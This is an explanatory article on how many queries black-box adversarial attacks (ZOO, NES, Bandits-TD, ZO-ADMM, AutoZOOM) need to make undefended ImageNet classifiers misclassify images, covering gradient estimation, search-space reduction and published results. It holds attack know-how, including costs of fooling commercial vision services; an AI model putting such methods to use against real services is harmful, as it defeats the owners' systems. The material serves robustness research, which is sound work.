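# How many queries black-box attacks need to fool undefended ImageNet classifiers

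## What a black-box attack is and what counts as a query

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice, or at least to change what they see in the picture. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of an arctic wolf that a classifier labels correctly before the alteration and as a shower curtain afterwards.

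NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first methods for producing such images against deep neural networks to 2013. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate how each pixel value affects each class score. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and can only submit images to the classifier, read the answers and decide what to submit next. Each submission is a query, meaning one evaluation of the target classifier on one image. Published query counts for the same few networks range from a handful to millions.

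### The classifier and the search problem

Most published query counts are for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Such a classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of d pixel values each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a probability P(k | x) for each class k. The 1,000 probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

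The running example is Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colour channels, so d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) attacks a copy that puts the correct class first for 78% of images. The other usual targets are ResNet-50, whose layers have shortcut connections around them, and VGG-16, a plain stack of small filters. ResNet-50 takes smaller images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. All three designs date from the mid-2010s. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, adds newer models such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16.

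An undefended classifier is one trained in the ordinary way, with nothing added to resist attacks. The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. NIST names two other kinds of defence that have remained effective: randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction under random noise, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no small change to the input can alter the prediction.

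The attacker starts with an image x₀ that the classifier correctly assigns to class y and looks for a small perturbation δ such that the classifier mislabels x₀ + δ. Every value of x₀ + δ must stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise it is no longer an image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a search within a small volume around the original image. A white-box attack guides the search with gradient descent, while a black-box attack has to rely on the classifier's answers, each of which requires a query.

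Some attacks fix a size limit in advance and look for any success inside it. Others add the size to the quantity they minimise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, an early attack on Inception-v3 by gradient estimation, minimise

‖δ‖² + c · loss(x₀ + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and the constant c sets how much success matters relative to size. An attack of the second sort has no built-in ceiling on δ, so its query count means little until one knows how large the perturbations came out.

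### The loss most attacks share

The predicted class by itself is a poor guide, because nearly every small change leaves it where it was. An attacker who sees the probabilities can do better by tracking a number that shows how close the image is to changing class. For any class c, define

M(c, x) = (max over k ≠ c of log P(k | x)) − log P(c | x).

M is the log score of the strongest class other than c, minus the log score of c. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, c is the true class y, and the attacker tries to raise M above zero so that some other class scores higher than y. In a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen wrong class t, the attacker sets c = t and tries to lower M below zero, where t has the highest score.

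Papers write this differently. Shukla and colleagues maximise the untargeted form. Chen and colleagues flip its sign so that both forms can be minimised, and they add a floor. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), a later attack that builds on ZOO, sets the floor at zero, so the loss stops falling once the attack has succeeded and the optimiser can then shrink the perturbation.

The formula descends from a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who compared logits, the raw numbers z(k) that a network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. A black-box attacker cannot see logits. But the conversion, known as softmax, is

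P(k | x) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(i),

and the denominator is the same for every class. It cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another, so log P(k | x) − log P(c | x) = z(k) − z(c). Taking logs of the published probabilities therefore recovers the differences between logits exactly, up to rounding.

Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason for the logarithm, which they found essential to their attack. A well-trained network often puts almost all its probability on one class, so an attacker can make real progress while the gap between the raw probabilities hardly changes. For example, if the true class stands at 0.999 and a perturbation lifts the strongest rival from 0.00001 to 0.0001, that gap shrinks by less than 0.0001, while M rises by about 2.3.

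Some attacks use a score other than M. Guo and colleagues lower the probability of the true class or raise that of the target. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks, score each candidate by the log probability of the target minus the log of the summed probabilities of all other classes. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) likens this score to the Carlini–Wagner loss. The two are close, but the *GenAttack* score is above zero only when the target has more than half of the total probability. The attack can succeed with much less, because the target only needs a higher probability than any other single class.

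### What the attacker sees, wants and may change

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's probabilities or other scores. In a label-only attack, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label, the attacker sees only the predicted class and so cannot compute M. A label-only attack usually starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as a photograph of the target class in a targeted attack, and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Zheng and colleagues therefore define the label-only problem as minimising the distance to the original image, subject to misclassification.

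Commercial services tend to fall between the two, returning scores for only the top few classes. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it returned at most ten classes, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for this middle case. The standard score-based experiment on ImageNet gives the attacker all 1,000 probabilities, which is more than most real services would provide.

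An attack can combine any type of access with any goal, and both choices greatly affect the number of queries. In targeted experiments, researchers usually pick the target class at random for each image.

Two measures of perturbation size are most common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ bound ε requires |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, so every pixel value may change by the full ε at once. Ilyas and colleagues use ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. An attack can easily enforce the bound by clipping any value that moves more than ε from the original back to the limit.

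ℓ2 distortion is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly still. The two norms don't convert into each other in any useful way. On Inception-v3, a perturbation inside the 0.05 bound can have any length up to 0.05 × √268,203, or about 25.9. Tu and colleagues further normalise ℓ2 distortion per pixel, which turns it into a very small number that nobody should set beside an unnormalised length. Neither norm measures visibility directly. Chen and colleagues call the best metric of similarity between an image and its altered version an open question.

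### Budgets, success and averages

The query budget is the number of queries after which an attack on an image counts as failed. Guo and colleagues include it in their definition of the problem as a constraint, alongside the limit on perturbation size. Budgets vary widely. Ilyas and colleagues allow a million queries in their main score-based experiment. Shukla and colleagues note that earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000, and they study attacks that use fewer than 200.

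The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeds within the query budget. Careful experimenters attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly. Inception-v3 mislabels about 22% of unmodified images, so if an untargeted attack included them, about a fifth of its successes would be images the classifier already got wrong.

Counting the queries themselves takes some care too:

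- An iteration is not a query. One iteration of ZOO, as Tu and colleagues run it, tests 128 pixel values with two evaluations each and so costs 256 queries, even if a graphics processor handles them as one batch.
- Preparatory queries count. The Bayesian method of Shukla and colleagues evaluates five random perturbations before the search proper starts, and these come out of the budget.
- Work that never touches the target is free. This covers training an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) on the attacker's own data, and any computation on a substitute model, another network that the attacker can inspect and uses to guess how the target behaves.
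- The stopping point matters. Tu and colleagues report the first success, the query at which the classifier is first fooled, separately from the queries needed to reach a given distortion afterwards.

Researchers then summarize the query counts for many images as a mean or a median. The distributions have long right tails because most images take few queries and a few take many more. If nine images take 500 queries each and a tenth image takes 50,000, the median is 500 and the mean is 5,450. Guo and colleagues prefer the median for this reason. Many researchers, including Shukla and colleagues, calculate both figures only over the images where the attack succeeded, which can make an attack with many failures look more efficient than it is.

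### Why anyone counts

Queries to a commercial service cost money. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai's image-moderation service cost $2.40 or more per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. A year later Google charged $1.50 per 1,000, and Guo and colleagues left most rival attacks out of their test on Google's service because some might have cost $150 per image.

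Queries also take time. Chen and colleagues estimate that one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, a million consecutive evaluations take about five and a half hours, not counting network delays or rate limits. A long run of nearly identical images may also attract attention. Suya and colleagues list avoiding suspicion, along with price and rate limits, as reasons an attacker might limit queries. They also describe a case where these reasons don't apply, in which the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine. The attacker can't read the parameters but can query the model as often as the hardware allows.

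Query efficiency matters to research mainly because wasteful attacks "may give a false sense of model robustness", as Tu and colleagues warn. Suppose a developer runs an attack for 10,000 queries and it fails. The model may be hard to fool, or the attack may have wasted its queries. For an undefended ImageNet classifier, the second explanation is much more likely because, as Guo and colleagues observe, seemingly all classifiers of natural images can be fooled by white-box attacks. The adversarial examples exist, and a high query count mostly reflects a poor way of finding them. Researchers working on defences have long made the same mistake. According to NIST, they repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them.

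The families of attack differ in how they use the classifier's outputs. Gradient estimation compares the losses of nearby images to estimate which way the loss slopes, then takes a step. A genetic algorithm ranks a population of candidate images by their scores and produces the next generation from the better ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the outputs so far and uses it to propose the next perturbation. Random search makes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves. Any of these methods can work on a small grid of values instead of all 268,203 in the image, then enlarge the result to full image size before each query.

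## Estimating gradients from queries

The gradient of the loss consists of d slopes, each showing how fast the loss changes as one pixel value changes. A white-box attacker gets all d slopes at once by backpropagation, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network, whereas a black-box attacker has to measure them with queries. Let f(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to lower, which is the loss plus, in some attacks, a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

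### One pixel value at a time

The plainest measurement is the symmetric difference quotient,

gᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. It takes two queries per pixel value, so one full gradient of Inception-v3 takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries, as Chen and colleagues point out. At 20 milliseconds per query that is about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. A one-sided quotient, which compares f(x + h·eᵢ) with f(x), brings the price down to 268,204 because f(x) needs only one query for all the pixel values. But its error shrinks only in proportion to h, while the error of the symmetric version shrinks with h².

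The attacker can't make h as small as they like. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error of the symmetric estimate by √d · (M·h²/6 + ε_f/h), where M limits how fast the curvature of f changes and ε_f is the largest error in any returned value. If the classifier rounds its probabilities, ε_f is at least the rounding error, and dividing by a tiny h magnifies it. Chen and colleagues use h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the attacker must be able to submit unrounded pixel values.

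ZOO makes the method practical with coordinate descent. The attacker picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and picks again, rather than estimating the full gradient before each update. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) gives the general form of such an estimate: difference quotients on a random subset of the coordinates, zeros elsewhere, and a multiplier (here d/128) that makes the estimate correct on average. ZOO can omit the multiplier because it uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each slope by a running average of its recent size, so constant factors cancel. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides by an estimate of the curvature. This requires only one more query per batch, for f(x) itself, but Adam was faster in their tests.

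Batching doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to visit every value, and one full pass still takes about 2,100 steps. ZOO therefore also searches a smaller grid, usually starting with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and enlarges the result to full size before each query. One pass over this grid takes 24 steps, or 6,144 queries. For difficult images, the attacker later moves to finer grids. There ZOO uses importance sampling, which divides the image into 8 × 8 regions and picks values more often from regions where the perturbation has changed most. These regions tend to lie on the main object rather than in the corners.

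In their untargeted experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked 150 images on Inception-v3, using only the small grid and a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images. Its mean ℓ2 distortion was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

The targeted experiment on this network used a single image, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. The attack tried to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano, a class to which the network had given a probability of 0.0006%. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, it first succeeded at step 17,403, about 560,000 queries later. An attack that used the largest grid from the start did not succeed within 20,000 steps. The ablation supports starting with a small grid, but one deliberately hard image can't show how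 many queries targeted attacks typically need.

### One number from a random direction

The attacker can also change every pixel value at once. Take a random direction u of length 1 and a small distance β. For a smooth f,

f(x + βu) ≈ f(x) + β · (u·∇f),

where u·∇f is the slope of f in the direction u. Rearranging gives the slope from two queries, and multiplying it by u turns it back into a vector the size of the image:

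g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)]/β · u.

Tu and colleagues use this estimator in AutoZOOM, with b as an adjustable scale.

Averaging over all directions shows the effect of b. The squares of the d entries of u add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, while the product of two different entries averages zero. The average of (u·∇f)u is therefore ∇f/d. Setting b = d makes the estimate correct on average, but the expected squared error of a single estimate is then d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient. With b = 1, the estimate is far too short on average, and the expected squared error is just under the squared length of the gradient, about the same as from guessing zero.

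Averaging over q directions reduces the noise. Tu and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the average that is smallest at b = dq/(2q + d), which is close to q when q is much smaller than d. They set b = q, and use q = 1 until the attack first succeeds.

An estimate hardly better than zero in squared error can still be useful, because squared error combines errors in length and direction, and the attacker can choose the length of the step separately. Whether the estimate points uphill matters more. Its inner product with the true gradient is b(u·∇f)², which is never negative, because if u points downhill, the quotient is negative and reverses it. So for small enough β, a step against the estimate never starts uphill, although it is nearly at right angles to the best direction. The cosine of the angle between them is typically √(q/d), which on Inception-v3 is about 0.002 for one direction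 and 0.01 for 25.

### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) reach nearly the same formula from a different starting point. Instead of lowering f at the image itself, the attacker lowers its average over a cloud of Gaussian noise around the image. If u has independent standard normal entries and σ sets the width of the cloud, the gradient of this average is

∇E[f(x + σu)] = E[f(x + σu)·u]/σ.

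The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, because differentiating with respect to the centre of the cloud acts only on the Gaussian density. The attacker can therefore estimate it by sampling. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in opposite pairs, u and −u, which gives

g = (1/2Qσ) · Σ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)]·uⱼ

for Q directions. This is the symmetric difference quotient again, along random directions and at a cost of 2Q queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, the first version of the same work, make the connection explicit. Random Gaussian vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so NES amounts to finite differences on a small part of a random set of axes.

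The attacker then takes a projected gradient step, moving every pixel value by the same amount (0.01 in this attack) in the direction given by the sign of its estimated slope, and clips the result to the ε bound. Because the step uses only the sign, the scale of the gradient estimate doesn't affect it.

Ilyas and colleagues use a population of 50 noisy images per step. By their description, this means 25 pairs and 50 queries, but their pseudocode, read literally, would use 50 pairs and 100 queries.

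In their main test, they attacked Inception-v3 using 1,000 random images, with a random target class for each and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images and took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each. The paper's 2017 version reports the same success rate for the same bound and query budget, but gives a mean of 24,780 queries rather than a median. Much of the gap is probably due to some images needing far more queries than most, which raises the mean more than the median.

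The 2017 version also attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 3,072 values each, and needed a mean of 4,910 queries. The ImageNet images had 87 times as many values but took only five times as many queries. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but the number of queries seems unlikely to grow in proportion to d.

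Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation methods. They base this estimate on the millions of queries that coordinate-wise methods needed for a successful targeted attack. They did not compare NES directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimises ℓ2 distortion and NES works inside an ℓ∞ bound.

### Reusing the last gradient and the neighbouring pixel

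NES estimates the gradient at each step without assuming anything about it in advance. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, argue that NES is close to optimal under that condition. Each pair of queries gives the slope in one direction, which is one linear equation about the gradient. There are far fewer equations than unknowns, so the natural estimate is the least-squares solution, the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations. Ilyas et al. prove a bound on how much better this solution can be than the NES estimate.

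The bound is very loose for realistic numbers. With 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, it allows the two inner products with the gradient g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², though they can never differ by more than ‖g‖². The conclusion still seems right, because the two solutions point in almost the same direction when the directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

The way to do better is to know something about the gradient in advance, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry use two regularities:

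- Successive gradients are alike. Along the path of an NES attack, the gradients at one step and the next have a cosine of about 0.9.
- Neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. If one averages the gradient over square tiles, the result still points in much the same direction as the original.

Their attack, Bandits-TD (for time and data), keeps a running guess v at the gradient and corrects it at every step. The guess has one value per tile and colour channel. With tiles of 6 × 6 pixels that makes about 7,500 values instead of 268,203. At each step the attacker draws a random direction u, forms the two vectors v + κu and v − κu, and tests a small move of the image along each. If J is the classification loss, which this attack tries to raise, the correction is

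Δ = [J(x + τ(v + κu)) − J(x + τ(v − κu))]/(κτ) · u,

where κ and τ are small constants. The attacker adds a multiple of Δ to v (the ℓ∞ version uses a multiplicative update that keeps every entry between −1 and 1), and then moves the image along the new v. The whole step takes two queries. Most of what v contains comes from earlier steps, so two queries only have to improve a guess that is already fairly good.

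In their main test, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 using 10,000 images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They tuned the settings of both NES and their own method by grid search. The Bandits-T variant of their method uses only the time prior.

| Attack | Bound | Mean queries, successes only | Failures | Mean queries on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
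| NES | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits-T | ℓ∞ | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandits-TD | ℓ∞ | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits-T | ℓ2 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits-TD | ℓ2 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

Under the ℓ∞ bound, the query count in the first column rises slightly when the attack reuses the last gradient (the time prior), because the attack then succeeds on harder images that NES failed on. The second column covers only the images NES solved. On those, the time prior saves 30% of the queries and tiling saves 42% of the remainder. Under the ℓ2 bound, the savings are 18% and 59%. Tiling, a kind of dimension reduction, therefore saves more than reusing the gradient does. The text of *Prior Convictions* gives the total ℓ2 saving as a factor of five, but the figures in the table give a factor of 2.9.

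Bandits-TD also improves on NES on other networks, though not evenly. Under the ℓ∞ bound, with settings tuned for Inception-v3, it lowers the mean number of queries from 1,397 to 722 on ResNet-50 and from 764 to 370 on VGG-16, with fewer failures on both. Under the ℓ2 bound on VGG-16, it fails on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. Its mean over successes is 594 queries, compared with 1,244 for NES, but its mean on the images NES solved is 1,219, so most of the apparent saving disappears.

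### Splitting the loss from the distortion

NES and Bandits-TD stay within a fixed bound and make no further effort to keep the perturbation small. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, want both a bound and a small perturbation, so they minimise

f(x₀ + δ) + γ‖δ‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and valid pixel values,

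where f is now the loss alone. Only f needs queries. The attacker can calculate the distortion and check the limits without any.

Their attack, ZO-ADMM, separates the two jobs with the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard technique for splitting an optimisation problem into easier parts. It keeps two copies of the perturbation. The copy δ deals with the loss, the copy z deals with size and limits, and a penalty of weight ρ pulls them together, along with a list w of multipliers that records their past disagreement. Each step has three updates:

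1. z ← (ρδ − w)/(ρ + 2γ), with every entry clipped to the allowed range.
2. δ ← (sδ + ρz + w − g)/(s + ρ), where g is an estimate of the gradient of f and s grows over time to shorten the steps.
3. w ← w + ρ(z − δ).

Only the update of δ requires queries. Solving it exactly could take thousands of gradient estimates, so Zhao and colleagues replace f with a linear approximation around the current δ, which needs only one. Limiting a different measure of distortion changes only the update of z, so the number of queries per step stays the same.

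To compute the gradient estimate g, ZO-ADMM averages one-sided difference quotients over Q = 20 random directions. All 20 quotients use the same value f(x₀ + δ), so each step takes 21 queries instead of the 40 that symmetric quotients would need. In the ZO-ADMM paper's experiments, this moderate Q gave a good trade-off between error and number of queries, and the method needed less than half as many queries as NES in a targeted comparison on ImageNet.

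### What one step costs

The table lists how many queries each method needs per step and how many complete steps fit within a limit of 10,000 queries. These counts cover only gradient estimation. A method that never evaluates the current image itself, such as NES, needs one more query each time the attacker checks whether that image already fools the classifier.

| Method | What a step measures | Queries per step | Steps in 10,000 queries |
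|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, symmetric | 268,203 slopes | 536,406 | 0 |
| Full gradient, one-sided | 268,203 slopes | 268,204 | 0 |
| ZOO | 128 slopes | 256 | 39 |
| NES, population of 50 | 25 directions, both sides | 50 | 200 |
| ZO-ADMM | 20 directions, one side | 21 | 476 |
| AutoZOOM before first success | 1 direction, one side | 2 | 5,000 |
| Bandits-TD | 1 direction, both sides of a running guess | 2 | 5,000 |

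The NES row uses the population size from the original attack. When comparing NES with Bandits-TD, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry chose 100 samples per step for NES under the ℓ∞ bound and 10 under the ℓ2 bound.

### Why cheap, noisy steps can beat exact ones

The analysis by Lin, Song and Xu (2025) in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* can be used to check whether a more precise gradient improves each step enough to justify the extra queries. For a function f whose slope can't change too abruptly, a step along the exact gradient guarantees a certain drop in f. Their analysis implies that, with the best step length, a step based on the average of q Gaussian directions guarantees a fraction q/(q + d + 1) of that drop in expectation.

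With symmetric quotients, the noisy step takes 2q queries, so it achieves 1/(2(q + d + 1)) of the exact drop per query. The full gradient takes 2d queries, so it achieves 1/(2d) per query. For q = 25 on Inception-v3, the two differ by about one part in ten thousand. The exact gradient therefore offers practically no extra guaranteed progress per query, and the attacker must make all 2d queries before taking a step.

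That delay matters because an attack can stop as soon as the classifier makes the required mistake. The median NES attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one symmetric gradient.

Even a rough estimate of the gradient can fool a classifier. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a single signed step of 0.05. They used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images. To a first approximation, such a step raises the loss only a fifth as much as one with all the signs correct, but this is often enough to fool an undefended network.

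A single NES estimate is far worse than that, with a cosine of 0.01 with the true gradient, but the attack accumulates estimates over many steps. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 231 steps of 25 directions would be equivalent to one estimate from 5,775 directions, with a cosine of about 0.15. In practice the gradient changes between steps and taking signs loses some information, so this is only a rough guide to how a long series of poor estimates can succeed.

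By contrast, Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage in standard methods such as line search, which tries several step lengths along one direction. They find that the number of random directions needed to bring the estimate's error below a fixed fraction of the gradient's length grows at least in proportion to the dimension d, with worse constants than for finite differences. They show that about 1,440d Gaussian directions suffice to get the error below half the gradient's length with 90% probability. They also note that two-query estimates force the optimiser to take steps about d times smaller.

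This doesn't contradict the attack results. Berahas and colleagues assume that the optimiser needs an accurate gradient, which is sensible for converging on a function's minimum. An attacker with fewer than d queries can't meet their accuracy condition using any of the methods they compare, but only needs to push an image across a nearby boundary.

The best number of directions per step, q, depends on how the attacker estimates the gradient. Lin and colleagues prove that with plain averaging, one direction per step makes the best use of a fixed budget. If the attacker instead projects the gradient onto the space spanned by the directions, as the least-squares solution does, more directions are generally better, and using all d is ideal. The distinction matters little for ImageNet attacks, because the two estimates point in almost the same direction when q is much smaller than d.

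Their accounting also omits the query for f(x), which a one-sided estimate needs in addition to one query per direction. With that query included, progress per query under plain averaging is proportional to q/[(q + 1)(q + d + 1)], which peaks at q = √(d + 1), or about 518 for Inception-v3. One direction per step achieves half the best rate, and the 20 directions used by ZO-ADMM achieve 96%. These figures assume a smooth function and the best step length, neither of which an attacker can count on, but they suggest that a moderate number of directions is a sound choice for one-sided quotients.

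### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on gradient estimators has mostly studied how to choose and combine directions. In *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*, Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025) compare independent random directions with structured sets, such as directions at right angles to each other. The structured sets gave considerably more accurate gradients with a similar amount of computation. They would probably help less in attacks on full-size ImageNet images, because 20 or 50 random directions in 268,203 dimensions are already almost at right angles. The benefit should be larger once the attacker has reduced the search to a few hundred values.

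Newer attacks still use the estimators from 2018. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) presents an attack that steers a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. The target doesn't reveal the gradient needed for steering, so the attack obtains an update from one of six existing query methods. These include NES, Bandits and ZO-signSGD, which averages one-sided quotients and uses the sign of the average as its update. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a paper on defence, describes gradient estimation as the most prominent approach to generating adversarial examples from scores.

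## Searching a smaller space with resizing or an autoencoder

A random direction in d dimensions captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the gradient, so an attack makes more progress per query when it has fewer values to vary. For optimisers that use only function values, Tu and colleagues cite convergence error bounds proportional to √(d/T), where T is the number of steps. Reducing d by some factor therefore reduces the number of steps needed for the same bound by that factor.

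An attacker can search over a short list δ′ of d′ values and use a decoder D to turn them into a perturbation the size of the full image. The classifier receives x₀ + D(δ′). The decoder can be as simple as the resizing function in any image editor.

### How much a smaller space can save

A 32 × 32 × 3 grid has 3,072 values, or 1.15% of the 268,203 in an Inception-v3 image. Each grid value controls a patch of roughly 9 × 9 pixels in one colour channel. According to the theory, this reduction could cut the number of queries by at most a factor of d/d′, which is 87 here.

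The actual saving is smaller because a coarse grid can't express every perturbation. Suppose the decoder is linear and preserves lengths, and let s be the share of the squared gradient that lies inside the space it can reach. One random direction then captures s/d′ of the squared gradient instead of 1/d, so the gain is

s · d/d′.

Reducing the dimension helps only if the gradient is concentrated in the space that remains. The gain is 87 if the grid captures the whole gradient and 8.7 if it captures a tenth of it. A subspace chosen at random would capture 1.15% on average, for a gain of exactly 1.

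The formula also assumes that the attacker picks the best length for each step. If every step has the same length, progress depends on the cosine between the step and the gradient rather than on the square of that cosine, so the gain is only the square root of s · d/d′, which is at most about 9 for the 32 × 32 grid.

### AutoZOOM's two decoders

AutoZOOM combines a decoder with the random-direction estimator. In its simpler version, the decoder enlarges each colour channel of the grid by bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring grid values and requires no training or data.

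The other version uses the decoder of an autoencoder that compresses images to 32 × 32 × 3 values. The attacker trains the whole autoencoder once, offline, to minimise average reconstruction error. The attack then discards the encoder and feeds δ′ to the decoder. Tu and colleagues hoped that a decoder trained on photographs would tend to produce useful perturbations, because earlier work had found that successful perturbations often contain a faint pattern resembling the target class.

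Their small ImageNet autoencoder shrinks the image to 128 × 128 pixels by ordinary resizing, then applies three convolutional layers and two rounds of pooling. The decoder roughly reverses these operations. They trained it on about 9,000 images from ten classes, and took both the attacked images and the target labels from the same ten classes. An attacker who didn't know which classes would matter might get a less suitable decoder.

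Like ZOO, the attack uses Adam for its updates. It uses one direction per step until it first succeeds, then averages over several per step to shrink the perturbation further. The benefit levels off at about four directions.

The objective is the same as ZOO's, ‖δ‖² + c · loss. The weight c starts at 10 in the ImageNet experiments, and the attack multiplies it by 10 after every 1,000 steps without a success. At the first success, the attack resets c to 10, then halves it every 1,000 steps.

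### Where AutoZOOM's saving comes from

Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 50 correctly classified images. They tested AutoZOOM and ZOO with each decoder, and all four attacks searched the same number of values. The step counts in the table are the mean queries divided by the queries per step.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Queries per step | Mean steps |
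|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 | 256 | 8,697 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 256 | 6,207 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 14,229 | 2 | 7,114 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 2 | 6,763 |

Little of AutoZOOM's 99.4% reduction in queries over ZOO comes from the autoencoder. With resizing in both attacks, switching from ZOO's estimator to a single random direction reduces the mean number of queries by a factor of 156. Replacing resizing with the autoencoder cuts the remaining queries by another 5%. If the attack has to reach a fixed distortion rather than just a first success, the autoencoder reduces queries by only 1%, to 14,915 from 15,064. Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for tests of robustness because it is easier to set up.

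The autoencoder helps ZOO more, cutting queries by 29% and raising the success rate by 16 percentage points (eight more successes on 50 images).

The quality of the gradient estimates does not easily explain the factor of 156. ZOO measures 128 of the 3,072 slopes with 256 queries, which captures an average of 1/6,144 of the squared gradient per query. One random direction captures an average of 1/3,072 with two queries, which is the same amount per query. The two attacks should therefore make similar progress per query, but in the experiment they made similar progress per *step*.

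Part of the reason may be that the schedule for c is based on steps rather than queries. ZOO therefore makes 256,000 queries before the first tenfold increase, while AutoZOOM makes 2,000. All four attacks took between 6,000 and 9,000 steps on average, enough for six to eight increases. If many images could be fooled only with a large c, ZOO would have made most of its queries before c reached that size. Basing the schedule on queries would have made the comparison of the estimators fairer.

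In the same experiment, a version of AutoZOOM that searched all 268,203 values directly did not succeed within 200,000 queries, at least 14 times as many as the reduced attack needed. Targeted attacks can still work without a reduced space, since the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues searches the full space of the same network and took a median of 11,550 queries. One likely reason for the difference is that NES averages 25 pairs of queries before each step, while AutoZOOM steps after a single direction. Adam scales its updates to a roughly constant size, so when the estimate is almost all noise, most of the movement is noise too.

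Reducing the search space helped only modestly on smaller images. It saved 35–40% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, even though the search space shrank by a factor of 16 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for MNIST.

AutoZOOM with resizing needed a mean of 1,695 queries for untargeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, and every attack succeeded. On the same images, ZOO needed a mean of 271,628 queries and succeeded on 94%.

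AutoZOOM's perturbations are harder to assess. At first success, their mean per-pixel ℓ2 distortion was about three times ZOO's. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) convert the autoencoder version's figure of 0.000136 to a Euclidean length of 26.7, nearly four times that of their own attack. But 26.7 is the published figure multiplied by 256 × 256 × 3, and Inception-v3 takes larger images, with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. If 0.000136 is the squared length divided by 268,203, which would match the quantity that AutoZOOM minimises, the length is only about 6.

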